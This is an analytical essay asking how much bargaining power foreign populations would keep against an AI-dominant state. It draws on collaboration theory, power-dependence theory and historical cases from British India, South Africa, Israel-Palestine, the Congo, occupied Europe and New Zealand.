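# What foreign cooperation an AI-dominant power would still need

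## What empires needed from local people and how leverage can be judged

An empire is a state that rules other peoples, usually distant ones and without their consent. Most empires had far more land and subjects than officials, so they relied on local people to collect taxes, interpret in the courts, guard the roads and fill much of the army. Because the rulers could not do without them, these people could sometimes get something in return. An AI-dominant power is a state, or a bloc led by one state, whose lead in artificial intelligence and robotics lets it out-produce and out-fight all others. It might have machines for most of the work that empires needed local people to do, but its government would still want some things from abroad, such as minerals, sites for bases, trade and stability. It is easier to judge how far those wants would protect anyone after looking at how much local people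 gained from empires' dependence on them, and why.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed a theory of empires' dependence on local people. Earlier writers had mostly explained European empires by conditions within Europe, either its capital or its rivalries. Robinson asked how a handful of Europeans had managed whole societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist movements later got them to leave. His answer to both questions was collaboration, a word he used neutrally.

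Foreign rule worked through two bargains. In the first, the ruler gave a local notable an office, a share of the revenue or armed backing against rivals, and the notable delivered tax, order and recruits. In the second, the notable's own people obeyed him only while he shielded them from the worst of the ruler's demands or had favors to hand out. If the ruler asked too much, the notable lost his following and became useless to the ruler. Empire stayed cheap while both bargains held. On Robinson's account, it ended when rulers ran out of local people willing to make them.

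Cooper (2023), in *Understanding Power Relations in a Colonial Context*, describes colonial Africa, where the population greatly outnumbered white officials, police and soldiers almost everywhere. Regimes needed people with local knowledge and standing, and a chief or emir whom nobody obeyed was useless to them. Chiefs could offer their clients better treatment over forced labor, taxes or land, and they often manipulated the white officials above them.

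None of this required annexation. Robinson and his colleague John Gallagher had earlier written about "informal empire", control through trade and pressure over countries that kept their own governments. *Informal Empire*, a history of the term, treats collaboration as the concept that made both formal and informal empire workable. An AI-dominant power that annexed no territory would still fall within Robinson's subject.

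*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) offers a rival account, treating imperialism as a response to disparities of power. When one side is much stronger, someone will try to turn the advantage into rule and will find reasons to do so. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a gap in strength can explain why conquest starts and Robinson's bargains can explain how so few people held on to what they had taken. But if machines both widened the gap and held the conquered territory, Robinson's bargains would explain little about how it was held.

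*Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, a volume of case studies from the sixteenth century to the mid-twentieth, also accepts that empires needed local help, but it criticizes Robinson's division between colonizer and colonized as too binary and too focused on elites. Don Pablo Paxbolon, who held colonial office in sixteenth-century Yucatán, captured fugitive Indians for the Spanish but also traded contraband with groups the Spanish had not subdued. Robinson thought of European settlers as ready-made collaborators, yet the planters of French Martinique bought their governor's favor during the Napoleonic Wars and would rather have handed the island to Britain than see their interests suffer.

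The word "collaboration" is a further difficulty. It reminds French and German readers of the Nazi occupation, and in former colonies it suggests treason to a nation that often did not yet exist. The Maori term *kupapa* now means a traitor, but in the New Zealand Wars of the nineteenth century it described people who stayed neutral, when there was no united Maori nation to betray. Bührer and her co-editors prefer "cooperation", which covers partners of unequal standing and allows that the weaker one had some bargaining power. They admit that it can make exploitation sound friendly, and that even "forced cooperation" is too mild for slavery. They keep "collaboration" for people who served foreigners knowing that the foreigners would wreck the society around them. Their example is Ghulam Husain Khan, who offered his services to the British in the 1770s and described how their misgovernment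 was draining Bengal. For questions of bargaining power, it is more useful to use the word neutrally, so that a collaborator is any local person or group whose work or authority a foreign ruler relies on.

If local people did not form a single side, they did not hold leverage as one group, so we need to ask which of them held it.

### British India in numbers

Members of Parliament kept asking ministers how many Britons and how many Indians served in India, and Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, contains the answers. The civil service figures come from Hansard (1931), the troop figures from Hansard (1930) and a Hansard entry three weeks later, the army officer figures from Hansard (1931), and the police figures from Hansard (1931).

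| Body | British or other European | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Civil Service, the senior administrators, January 1931 | about 870 | 427 |
| Soldiers, 1930 | about 59,700 | about 143,000 |
| Indian Army officers with a King's commission, March 1931 | 3,009 | 105 |
| Indian Police Service, the senior police officers, January 1931 | more than 500 | 144 |

Three of these entries were calculated from other figures. The minister said the 427 Indian civil servants were 33 percent of the service, which implies a total of about 1,290, about 870 of them Europeans. The figure of 3,009 British officers is the total of 3,114 minus the 105 Indians. The number of Indian soldiers is based on a stated ratio of 2.4 Indian soldiers to each British one.

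The census of 1931 counted roughly 271 million people in the provinces under direct British rule, and some 80 million more in states under Indian princes. Counting only people under direct rule, there was one European member of the civil service for about every 310,000 people and one British soldier for about every 4,500. Even these ratios overstate the British share of the work, because the Indian Civil Service was only the top layer, and the provincial services beneath it had always recruited locally, according to Hansard (1930). The Indian Civil Service itself had 253 Indian members in 1924 and 367 in 1929.

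British rulers in India knew that their Indian soldiers might turn on them. In 1857 the sepoys, the Indian soldiers of the army in the north, had done so after decades of loyal service. A commission then fixed the ratio of British to Indian troops, which was one to two in the Bengal Army. By 1930 the minister named the Royal Air Force and the Royal Tank Corps among the factors behind the current ratio. Hansard (1931) shows that more than one in six of the British soldiers in India served in the artillery. Machinery therefore already affected how many local soldiers a ruler could safely employ, though it had not come near to replacing them. *Collaborators, mercenaries or patriots?*, a study of African troops in Southern Rhodesia, calls the shortage of white manpower for policing the British Empire chronic.

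Britain needed Indian soldiers, but not from any particular community. *Changes in the Communal Composition of the Indian Army*, a table published by the Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar, shows that between 1914 and 1930 the share of Punjabi Muslims in the army rose from 11.1 to 22.6 percent, while the share of Sikhs fell from 19.2 to 13.6 percent. Brahmins from upper India fell from 1.8 percent to none, and Muslims from Madras from 3.5 percent to none. If a community asked for too much or fell under suspicion, recruiters would turn to others.

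### Leverage as dependence

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson put the underlying idea into a rule. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that nobody simply "has" power, because power is a property of a relation between two parties. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

Pab = Dba

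The same holds in the other direction, Pba = Dab, and the stronger party's advantage is the difference between the two, Pab − Pba. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something B controls and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere, taking into account the effort and expense. Emerson left the exact form of this function to be determined by experiment. He defined power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome if it tried, so a quiet province may have considerable leverage it has not yet used.

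His illustration is a pair of children who have only each other to play with and are therefore equals. A third child moves in and befriends one of them, who now needs the old playmate less and slowly starts to dominate, although the old playmate is as good company as before. Similarly, a clerk loses leverage over a ruler when a machine can do the clerk's work, even if the clerk is as good at the job as before.

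The weaker side can also become dependent, as happened in Hyderabad, a formally independent state in southern India. Its ruler, the Nizam, let the British in during the late eighteenth century because he wanted troops against his Indian rivals. Bührer and colleagues describe the first British envoys there as would-be clients who had to follow the court's diplomatic customs. Once the Nizam could not manage without the troops, the British used them to rule Hyderabad indirectly. A government that let an AI-dominant power's machines run its defenses would risk a similar dependence.

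The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about trade in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Trade benefits both countries, so either can threaten to stop it, and the one that would lose less has more leverage. Suppose two countries trade goods worth 10 billion dollars a year in total. If one economy produces 50 billion and the other 20 trillion, the trade equals a fifth of the small country's output and one two-thousandth of the large one's. The comparison can change when the small country sells a part that the large one cannot make or buy elsewhere, because the large country then loses everything that depends on the part, which may be worth many times its price.

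In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Eichengreen recalls that Hirschman's book went almost unnoticed when it appeared, and credits it with founding what economists now call geoeconomics. He stresses its argument that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Liu and Yang's *International Power* (2025) tests Hirschman's predictions on modern data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, so power over others is not strictly proportional to economic size. They also find that countries expecting a dispute adjust their trade beforehand to build up power, which means that leverage tends to shrink before it is used if others can anticipate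 it.

In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman revised his earlier account of dependence. He argued that a dependent country may work harder to escape than the dominant country works to keep it dependent, because the dominant country's officials have many other partners to think about. Some small states have benefited a good deal from this inattention, but they may not be able to rely on it against a power whose AI systems can watch every partner at once.

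### Five tests, and how labor does on them

Emerson and Hirschman between them suggest five questions to put to anything that people abroad might withhold:

1. How much does the other side need it?
2. Can the other side seize it?
3. How fast can the other side replace it?
4. Who can withhold it?
5. Can those people act together?

Need, seizure and replacement determine how dependent the stronger party is. The answers to the last two questions, which are about the holders, determine whether that dependence leads to concessions and who receives them.

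Labor gave local people leverage because colonial governments needed it every day and could not stockpile a night patrol or a porter's march, so a stoppage hurt at once. Labor was also fairly hard to seize, even though much of it was forced, because forcing people to work takes other people to watch them all day. In the British, French and Portuguese colonies of Africa between 1918 and 1959, much of this fell to native guards, who policed the countryside and organized the forced labor. Bührer and her co-editors report that the guards often served far from home, on poor pay and with little backing from their superiors, and that many extorted goods and services from the villagers. The authorities tolerated the extortion because they needed the guards. Coercion shifted part of the rulers' dependence from the laborers to the guards, so they still depended on local people.

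Replacing all the local people an empire relied on was slow. Britain did not have 143,000 spare soldiers to replace the Indian ones, and local standing was harder to bring in from outside than manpower. In Cameroon, German officials gave the title of chief to men who had held quite different positions, and sometimes had to back down when a community objected that "its" chief had no right to the post. Replacing one group with another was much easier, as the army table shows. Emerson asks whether people rank the physicist above the plumber because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace. He thought scarcity was most of the reason. Employers could therefore pay each worker little even when they could not do without the workforce as a whole.

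Labor was an unusual source of leverage because each worker could withhold their own, so some of the benefit reached ordinary people, even if chiefs and foremen took a share. Leverage from a mine or a port goes to whoever controls the site. Cooper points to Nigeria and the former Belgian Congo, both rich in resources, where elites fought after independence over connections with foreign companies that enriched a few of them at everyone else's expense.

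Leverage is hard to use when it is spread among many people. Spain's small forces in the Americas beat the Aztecs and the Inca with the help of those empires' local enemies. Léopold Senghor, the Senegalese poet who sat in the French National Assembly from 1945, distinguished the "vertical" tie between a colony and its ruler from the "horizontal" ties among the colonized, and thought Africans needed both to get anything out of France. He was partly right. After a wave of strikes in French West Africa from 1946 to 1950, officials concluded that the best-organized Africans would keep demanding French wages and benefits until they got them, which Paris thought it could not afford. It handed some power to each territory separately, hoping to weaken the ties between them, and by 1960 the territories had become separate independent states. Other pressures besides the strikes contributed to this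 outcome. France had granted its colonial subjects citizenship after the war, which gave them a claim to equality, and revolutions in Vietnam and Algeria had shown officials that refusing demands might lead to revolt.

### Two stages of automation

Leverage depends on which work machines can do at a given time. During cognitive automation, AI does most desk work while people still do most physical work. Full automation comes later, when robots also do most physical work, including mining, building and soldiering. How an AI lead might grow into dominance is a separate and much-disputed question.

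If the British in India had had cognitive automation, they could have done without the clerks, translators, tax assessors and most of the civil service, both Indian and British. They would still have needed the 143,000 soldiers, the constables and the men who laid the railway track. Office workers would have lost leverage, but soldiers and railway workers would have kept theirs, and for a while a strike by them might have hurt as much as before.

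Cooper argues that the challenge to colonial rule came more from people in the middle, such as teachers, civil servants, wage workers and farmers who grew for export, than from a uniformly downtrodden mass. The educated among them could use the rulers' own principles to make demands, asking why French or British rights depended on race. Cognitive automation would first take bargaining power from many of the people who had been best at using it to make political claims. It would leave that power with soldiers and laborers, whom rulers had long experience dividing.

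Full automation would extend to soldiers and laborers too. It would change whether a dominant power could take cooperation by force, as well as whether it needed that cooperation or could replace it. Colonial rulers who forced people to work had to trust the guards. Robot guards would not have to be paid and would have no family ties to local people. A government with enough of them could force people to do whatever work it still wanted from humans without recruiting new collaborators as enforcers.

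A country that sells copper could therefore be in a decent bargaining position in the first stage and a poor one in the second, even if its reserves stay the same. While people dig the copper, the miners, the railway workers and the government can each interrupt the supply. Once robots dig it, only whoever controls the land has leverage, and only for as long as they can keep the land. Some peoples had only their land to bargain with under the old empires, where settlers wanted it and had little use for their labor.

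## Historical cases in which rulers did or did not need local labor

People whose labor a ruler needed often fared better than those who had only their land to bargain with, as we would expect if dependence on labor protected people. But in the Congo Free State, a huge demand for workers led to one of the worst regimes in colonial history, and the Māori of New Zealand won a treaty from Britain although Britain had little use for their labor.

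### Settlers who wanted the land

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settler colonies follow a "logic of elimination". An ordinary colony depends on its subjects' labor, so its rulers want them there. Settlers come to stay and want the land for themselves, so the people already on it are in the way. Elimination could mean killing them, but also driving them out, breaking up the land they held in common, or absorbing their children into settler society until nobody had a claim left. Wolfe distinguished elimination from genocide, though he thought it had sometimes become genocidal.

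Part of his evidence was American racial rules. A slave owner gained property whenever an enslaved woman had a child, and whites counted a child with any known African ancestry as Black. But each additional Native person was another claimant to land, and officials measured Native descent in fractions, so the grandchildren of mixed marriages could drop off the rolls. These rules enlarged the group whose labor whites wanted and shrank the group whose land they wanted. Whites needed enslaved people's work and still denied them freedom, so being needed was not enough to secure it.

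The Cherokee of the American Southeast had a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. But settlers wanted the land for cotton, and prospectors had found gold on it. In 1838 and 1839 the US Army rounded up some 16,000 Cherokee and sent them west of the Mississippi, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died. Planters used enslaved Black people to work much of the Southeast's new cotton land, and traders had marched many of them in from older states.

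From 1887, US federal law divided reservations into family plots and opened much of the remaining land to buyers. Native landholding fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 48 million in 1934. The 1900 census counted roughly 237,000 Native people, while estimates for the same territory before European contact range from around two million to more than five million. Imported diseases killed many Native people, perhaps most, so settlers' demand for land can't explain the whole decline, although hunger and forced marches made the diseases deadlier.

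In *Settler colonial studies*, Schayegh (2024) brings together several objections that historians have raised to Wolfe. Settlers did use native labor, often a great deal of it. In Kenya, some Kikuyu leaders forced their own people to work for the settler state. In Palestine, under late Ottoman and then British rule, large Jewish growers employed tens of thousands of Palestinians, who cost less than Jewish workers, and labor Zionists condemned the growers for it. Settlers therefore disagreed about whether they needed native workers, and whether they did depended partly on which side won.

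Wolfe's choice of cases is a more serious problem. He and his followers in principle reserved the term "settler colony" for places where settlers became the majority and won independence, chiefly the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Wolfe classed South Africa as a colony with settlers in it, and French Algeria, despite its very large settler population, hardly matters to the theory. If a colony counts only once its settlers have replaced the natives, settler colonies replace natives by definition. Wolfe may still be right about the settlers' motives, but his list of cases can't confirm it.

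Northern Australia complicates his account because its cattle stations relied on Aboriginal stockmen, who earned far less than white ones. In 1966 the Gurindji stockmen of the Northern Territory struck for equal pay, and Schayegh credits trade union support with helping them succeed. Equal wages took effect at the end of 1968. Many station owners then sent Aboriginal workers and their families away and mustered cattle with helicopters and motorbikes. It is hard to say how much of this the higher wages caused, because the machines were becoming cheaper anyway. But workers who use their leverage to win higher wages also give employers a reason to replace them, and in this case machines were available to do so.

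### South Africa, where whites came to depend on Black labor

South African settlers began by taking land and came to rely on Black labor only after prospectors found diamonds and gold in the nineteenth century. MERIP's *Moving Beyond the Apartheid Analogy in Palestine and South Africa* (2020), a magazine article about a visit by young Palestinian activists, describes elimination as the settlers' governing logic for the first two centuries.

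The first result was more coercion. Under apartheid, the regime of racial separation that began in 1948, Black people could not vote for the country's leaders, most could not own property, and nobody classed as African could live in a city without a pass. A worker fired for shirking or organizing could lose the pass, and with it the right to stay. The state had also taken land from African farmers, which left many with little choice but to work for whites. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood, who describes this system in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), calls such societies oligarchic, meaning that the wealthy rely on state force to get labor more cheaply than a free market would supply it.

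Yet the same workers could stop the mines and factories. Black workers struck on an unprecedented scale in the early 1970s, and protest spread through the townships, the segregated Black suburbs, after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976. The government responded with repression and limited reforms, including legal recognition of Black unions in 1979. Unionists used the reforms to build a movement that demanded the vote as well as better pay. Township residents rose up again from 1984 to 1986, and the government arrested tens of thousands of activists to suppress the revolt.

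Wood argues that the army could contain the unrest but not end it, and that business owners' losses gradually changed what they wanted. They had long supported white rule because it kept labor cheap and obedient. Once it no longer did, a growing number of executives opened talks with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and pressed the government to negotiate. Owners and workers depended on each other for their incomes, so both stood to gain from a settlement that ended the strikes, boycotts and sabotage. The ANC accepted a liberal economy, white owners kept most of their wealth, and in 1994 the Black majority voted for the first time.

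Black workers in South Africa had leverage as a group but very little as individuals. In August 1987 about 300,000 Black mineworkers struck for three weeks. The companies dismissed tens of thousands of them, and the union went back without the raise it had demanded. Many of the protesters who made the country hard to govern were schoolchildren or unemployed, so they had no labor to withhold.

MERIP lists other pressures on the regime: foreign boycotts, diplomatic isolation, armed resistance, and a public service that white workers were leaving for private firms. The fall of the Soviet Union also mattered, because it weakened the ANC's main foreign backer and made a deal with the ANC less frightening to whites. These explanations are hard to separate from the regime's dependence on Black labor. In Wood's account, foreign governments tightened sanctions because of the repression, which was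 itself a response to the uprising. Demography is just as hard to separate from labor, since whites were roughly one in seven of the population and could hardly have run an industrial economy without Black workers.

The vote did not bring the workers much of the wealth. MERIP's delegation visited Alexandra, an overcrowded Johannesburg township a five-minute drive from one of Africa's richest districts. The delegation's hosts argued that the settlement had left white property intact and weakened the unions that had helped win it.

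### Israel, which replaced Palestinian workers

Israel's founders mostly tried to avoid depending on Palestinian labor. According to MERIP, the Zionist movement kept Palestinians out of its workforce from the start and put Jewish settlers in their place. After Israel occupied the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, it began to employ workers from there, roughly 110,000 by 1987. They made up around two-fifths of all employed people in the territories but only about 7 percent of Israel's workforce. As in Hirschman's account of unequal trade, the Palestinians stood to lose far more from a stoppage than their employers did.

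Palestinians used both strikes and street protests in the first intifada, or uprising, which began in December 1987. According to MERIP, the strikes did less damage than those in South Africa because Palestinian workers could not disrupt the state's whole infrastructure. During the 1990s Israel restricted Palestinians' entry and recruited workers from Thailand, Romania, China and elsewhere. Palestinians became a much smaller part of Israel's formal workforce after the second intifada began in 2000.

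Mona Younis's *Liberation and Democratization* (2000) compares the South African and Palestinian national movements and attributes their different fortunes to whether the colony used native labor. South Africa did, so a large and fairly united working class formed, and by the 1980s its unions could push the ANC toward mass politics. Israel excluded Palestinians from its workforce, so their working class stayed small and divided and had less influence on the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Younis rejects demography, foreign support and the strength of the state as rival explanations because she thinks they partly reflect how well each movement did.

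Younis's reply works better for foreign support, which a successful movement can attract, than for the other differences between the South African and Palestinian cases. Israel had a Jewish majority within its own borders that could staff its army and most of its economy, whatever the Palestinians did. The PLO also spent long years in exile and depended on neighboring governments, as MERIP notes. The two movements also had different goals. Black South Africans could win by gaining equal votes in an existing state, but most Palestinian leaders wanted their own state on land that Israel held and was settling. A negotiated share of power in a single country would not have met that demand. Younis could therefore be right about labor even if labor did not decide the outcome.

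Israel has cut its use of Palestinian workers much further since 2023. After an attack led by the Palestinian armed group Hamas killed almost 1,200 people in Israel on October 7 of that year, Israel invaded Gaza, closed its crossings with the West Bank and revoked most work permits. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, reports that the number of Palestinians working inside Israel's pre-1967 line fell from 178,000 before the attack to 35,300 in early 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces housing crisis due to reliance on foreign workers*, published in August 2026, puts the prewar figure at 150,000, of whom 92,000 worked legally, and the current one at 20,000. It also reports a record 250,000 foreign workers in Israel, with Thailand and India the largest sources. The government caps foreign workers at 3.3 percent of the population, or about 330,000.

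Israel has struggled to replace Palestinian workers with foreign ones. *إسرائيل تفشل في تعويض غياب العمال الفلسطينيين* (2026), a report by the Palestinian radio network Ajyal on figures presented to a parliamentary committee, describes one infrastructure project that needed about 5,000 workers and got 370 foreigners. About 44,000 foreign workers had left their sites within three years, some of them for illegal jobs in other industries. Most Palestinian workers had gone home at night, but foreign workers need housing, which is scarce in Israel. In October 2026 the construction ministry was still asking for 20,000 more foreign workers, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Минстрой требует разрешить ввоз в Израиль еще 20 тысяч иностранных рабочих* (2026).

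Ministers have accepted these costs. Israel National News' *Economy Minister* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Economy Minister Nir Barkat firmly opposed bringing Palestinian workers back and promised a higher quota for foreign workers. That same week, the outlet's *IDF* (2026) reported that the army would let Palestinian laborers return to jobs in West Bank settlements, so even this government still had some use for their labor.

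The Palestinians have lost much more than Israel has. *The situation of workers of the occupied Arab territories* (2026), a report by the UN's International Labour Organization, describes Gaza's workplaces as in ruins and unemployment in the West Bank as high. Reported deaths in Gaza had passed 72,000 by April 2026. The number of Palestinians working in Israel had been rising before the attack, and Israel excluded them only afterward, so a falling need for their labor does not explain the war. Palestina Komitee, a campaign group and so a weaker source, puts the share of employed Palestinians who worked in Israel at 13 percent in 2020 and more than 20 percent in 2022. Israel's moderate dependence on Palestinian labor didn't prevent the war, and once Israel saw the workers as a security threat, it accepted the economic cost of excluding them.

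### The Congo Free State, where need brought force

King Leopold II of Belgium privately owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. He needed African labor more than almost any other ruler of the time because the territory's main source of profit was wild rubber, which grew on vines scattered through the forest. Only people who knew the forest could collect it, and machines could not help them. Rubber exports rose from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901.

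Guards could not follow every rubber collector into the forest, so officials and company agents set each village a quota and held the wives hostage until the men came back with the rubber. Soldiers burned villages that fell short. Some commanders demanded a severed hand for every cartridge spent, as proof that their men had not wasted ammunition on game, and soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number. The death toll is uncertain because nobody had taken a census beforehand. Schayegh cites an estimate of several hundred thousand to millions.

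Scarce labor tends to raise pay because workers have better alternatives, but it also tends to encourage force because each hour of forced work is more valuable. Leopold's agents in the Congo had removed the alternatives. Villagers could not sell rubber to rival buyers, and leaving meant abandoning captive relatives. The collectors lived in many separate communities and could not act together across a territory about eighty times the size of Belgium. Some villages revolted or fled, and some of Leopold's African soldiers mutinied, but the system survived. Agents earned commissions on the rubber they delivered and had no stake in a district's long-term population.

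Relief came largely from outside. Missionaries, a British consul and the campaigner E. D. Morel publicized the killings, and the scandal led Belgium to take the colony from its king in 1908. By then rubber vines were running out in some districts, and Asian plantations were about to take over the market.

Leopold's rule was extreme, but coercion of this kind was common. Bührer and colleagues write that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it violently. According to Schayegh, governments in British, French, Italian and Portuguese Africa used forced labor into the 1930s and expanded it again in the Second World War. Rulers who needed labor could also destroy the supply of it. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the army killed most of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908, although the colony's settlers relied on Herero workers and later complained of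 a labor shortage. Colonial governments had some interest in keeping workers alive, and Schayegh gives their campaigns against sleeping sickness as an example. But he argues that a ruler who values people only for their work regards each of them as expendable.

### Occupied Europe

Factory work is harder to compel than rubber collecting, which could be supervised with just a weighing scale. In the early twentieth century, some writers argued that conquest was no longer profitable because a modern economy would stop producing if a foreign army seized it. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tests this idea on several occupations, including Germany's occupation of Western Europe from 1940 to 1944, and finds that a ruthless conqueror could take a great deal. By most estimates, France's payments to Germany peaked in 1943 at no less than a third of French output.

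Germany relied on local people's compliance in occupied Western Europe during the Second World War. Fairly few German officials supervised French, Belgian, Dutch and Danish civil servants, who went on collecting taxes and issuing ration cards. Manufacturers took German orders because they would otherwise have had to close, and workers stayed in their jobs because they needed the wages and food. Liberman argues that modern industry made control easier, since railways, telephones and police files gave the occupier a few central points to hold. A worker who refused faced punishment alone, while any benefit from refusing was spread over the whole country. Armed resistance stayed small until an Allied victory looked likely.

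Workers could still bargain a little. Belgian steelworkers and miners struck over food and pay in May 1941 and won an 8 percent raise. When Germany drafted young Frenchmen to work in German factories, thousands hid in the countryside, and some joined the armed resistance. So the occupier had reason to feed and pay industrial workers, but that reason did not extend to everyone around them. In February 1941, workers in Amsterdam struck against the persecution of Jews. The Germans broke the strike within days and went on to murder about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands.

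Nazi Germany wanted land in Poland and the western Soviet Union for German settlers, and its planners expected to expel or starve tens of millions of people. German forces captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about two million of them had died by February 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. Late in 1941, as the war continued and German factories ran short of workers, Hitler approved using the prisoners for labor. They continued to die in large numbers, but at a much lower rate.

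The prisoners are among the best evidence that a ruler's need for labor protects people, because the ruler, the victims and the ideology stayed the same while the need for workers changed. That need kept some of them alive but did not bring them decent treatment. The contrast between West and East is weaker evidence, since Nazi racial doctrine also ranked Slavs far below the Dutch or the French. Liberman's conquerors gained a great deal from other people's skill, which an AI-dominant power could do without under full automation.

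### The Great Lakes, where nations had a choice of allies

Native nations in the Great Lakes region had leverage for about a century and a half, mostly because Europeans there were competing with each other. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how they used it. The French numbered perhaps 60,000 in Canada by the 1750s, against well over a million British colonists to the south, and they needed Algonquian-speaking nations to supply furs and fight beside them. The French could not command these allies, who still could not easily do without French guns, cloth and help against the Iroquois.

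White uses the term "middle ground" for the customs that developed between the French and their Algonquian allies, which neither side would have invented alone. When a Native man killed a Frenchman, French law called for an execution, while Algonquian custom allowed the killer's relatives to "cover" the dead with gifts. Over many such killings, the two sides improvised procedures that combined both approaches. The French governor went by a title meaning "father", but his allies expected him to act as their own fathers did, mediating quarrels and giving generously rather than issuing orders.

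Britain defeated France in North America in 1760. General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, saw no further reason to win the goodwill of Native nations with gifts, so he cut the gifts and restricted gunpowder sales. In 1763 a loose alliance associated with the Ottawa leader Pontiac captured eight British forts. British officials resumed the gifts, and a royal proclamation that year forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. After the United States became independent, Britain needed the same nations as a buffer against it, so they regained some bargaining power.

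This lasted until the War of 1812. In the peace treaty, the United States promised to restore Native nations to the position they had held in 1811, but it did not do so and Britain did not insist. Settlers had already increased Ohio's population from about 45,000 in 1800 to about 231,000 in 1810. Without a rival power to turn to, the nations of the region lost most of their remaining land within a few decades.

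The fur trade did depend on Native labor, since hunters trapped the animals and women dressed the skins, so the Native nations' leverage came partly from their work. But they got their best terms for furs when a second buyer was available, as Emerson's rule predicts, because they depended less on any one European power when another was willing to take its place. Bührer and colleagues limit White's concept to situations where neither side can expect large-scale support from home, and an AI-dominant power would have that support almost everywhere. By definition, it would also have no equal rival for weaker countries to turn to. A middle power, meaning a country with a strong economy but no frontier AI developer of its own, might have more bargaining power while two leading states are still competing than after one has won.

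### The Māori, who won a treaty and then had to win it again

In 1840 New Zealand had about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of them armed with muskets. Britain wanted to control the British settlers who were arriving anyway and keep the French out, and to do both cheaply. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi over several months. In the English text they gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori text they gave the Crown a right of governance and kept their chieftainship. The Crown and Māori still dispute the difference.

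Britain had no plantations or mines in New Zealand that depended on Māori workers. The chiefs had leverage because their people were numerous, had guns and held the land, and for a time because Māori farmers supplied much of Auckland's food. That leverage shrank as settlers arrived, and by 1858 Europeans slightly outnumbered Māori. In the wars of the 1860s Britain sent more than 10,000 soldiers, and the colonial government confiscated over a million hectares. In 1867 it gave Māori men the vote for four seats in parliament, where they could always be outvoted. Ten years later the chief justice called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity" in law.

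New Zealand began making concessions to Māori again a century later. In 1975, the year of a Māori march to parliament over land, it passed the Treaty of Waitangi Act and set up a permanent tribunal to investigate breaches. Schayegh gives three reasons why Indigenous peoples in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States made gains in that period. Their populations were growing and moving to cities, where more of them joined unions and entered professions. Activists organized them. And Western governments had become sensitive about their reputations during the Cold War and decolonization. Two Aboriginal petitions to the United Nations alarmed the Australian government in 1970, while Latin American military dictatorships paid little attention to campaigns by foreign organizations.

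By this time the Māori had some labor to withhold, but their influence came mostly from being citizens who could vote, sue and march in a country that cared what others thought of it. An outside population would have no vote in the AI-dominant power. A treaty could still be worth having because later generations can revive a written promise, but the Māori waited more than a century before theirs helped them much, and the New Zealand government has returned only a small part of the land.

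### Oil enclaves, where the wells need few local people

Modern oil production already comes close to extraction without local labor. In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), the anthropologist James Ferguson compares Angola's offshore oil with Zambia's older copper mines. The copper companies needed tens of thousands of resident workers, so they built houses, schools and hospitals, and the miners formed strong unions. Ferguson calls such investment socially thick. Foreign specialists fly in and out to work on Angola's platforms, and most of the oil never touches Angolan soil, so the companies can wall off what they need and ignore the rest of the country.

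Such an enclave doesn't need a peaceful country around it. Angola was in civil war for most of the years from 1975 to 2002, yet its oil output grew over the period. In the 1980s, Cuban soldiers invited by Angola's Marxist government guarded an American company's installations against rebels armed by the United States. Ferguson notes that some of Africa's most violent and corrupt states attracted a good deal of capital, and concludes that investors do not reward good government in the way development agencies suggest.

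An oil company needs a license to operate in Angola, and whoever controls the recognized government can sell one. Oil money therefore made the president's circle rich while most Angolans remained poor. Very few people hold this leverage, as in the struggles over foreign companies that Cooper describes in Nigeria and the former Belgian Congo. A government funded by oil revenue also depends less on its people's taxes, so they have less influence over it.

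People outside an enclave can sometimes force the government to share its revenue. Nigeria's oil comes partly from wells and pipelines in the populated creeks of the Niger Delta, and in the 2000s armed groups there sabotaged pipelines, kidnapped staff and shut down a large share of production. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty with monthly payments, which roughly 30,000 people eventually joined. More of the money went to fighters than to the villages whose fishing grounds the oil had polluted. Companies also moved more of their investment offshore, where attacks are harder.

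### How far the comparison can go

These cases are enough to show that a ruler's need for labor doesn't guarantee protection, since the Congo's rubber collectors were indispensable as a group and still died in enormous numbers. They also show that groups can win concessions in other ways, as the Great Lakes nations and the Māori did, mainly through alliances, arms and possession of land. The cases don't show how much protection labor usually gave. They are few, they are famous partly because they are extreme, and they differ in nearly everything at once, including disease, racial doctrine, weapons, numbers and the presence of rival powers.

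Changes within a single case are better evidence than contrasts between countries. South African mine owners, the German camps for Soviet prisoners and Australian cattle stations each came to need a group's labor more or less than before, while the people on both sides stayed much the same. In all three, the group's treatment shifted in the direction Robinson's theory of collaboration would suggest. But other things changed at the same time, such as the course of the war or the price of helicopters.

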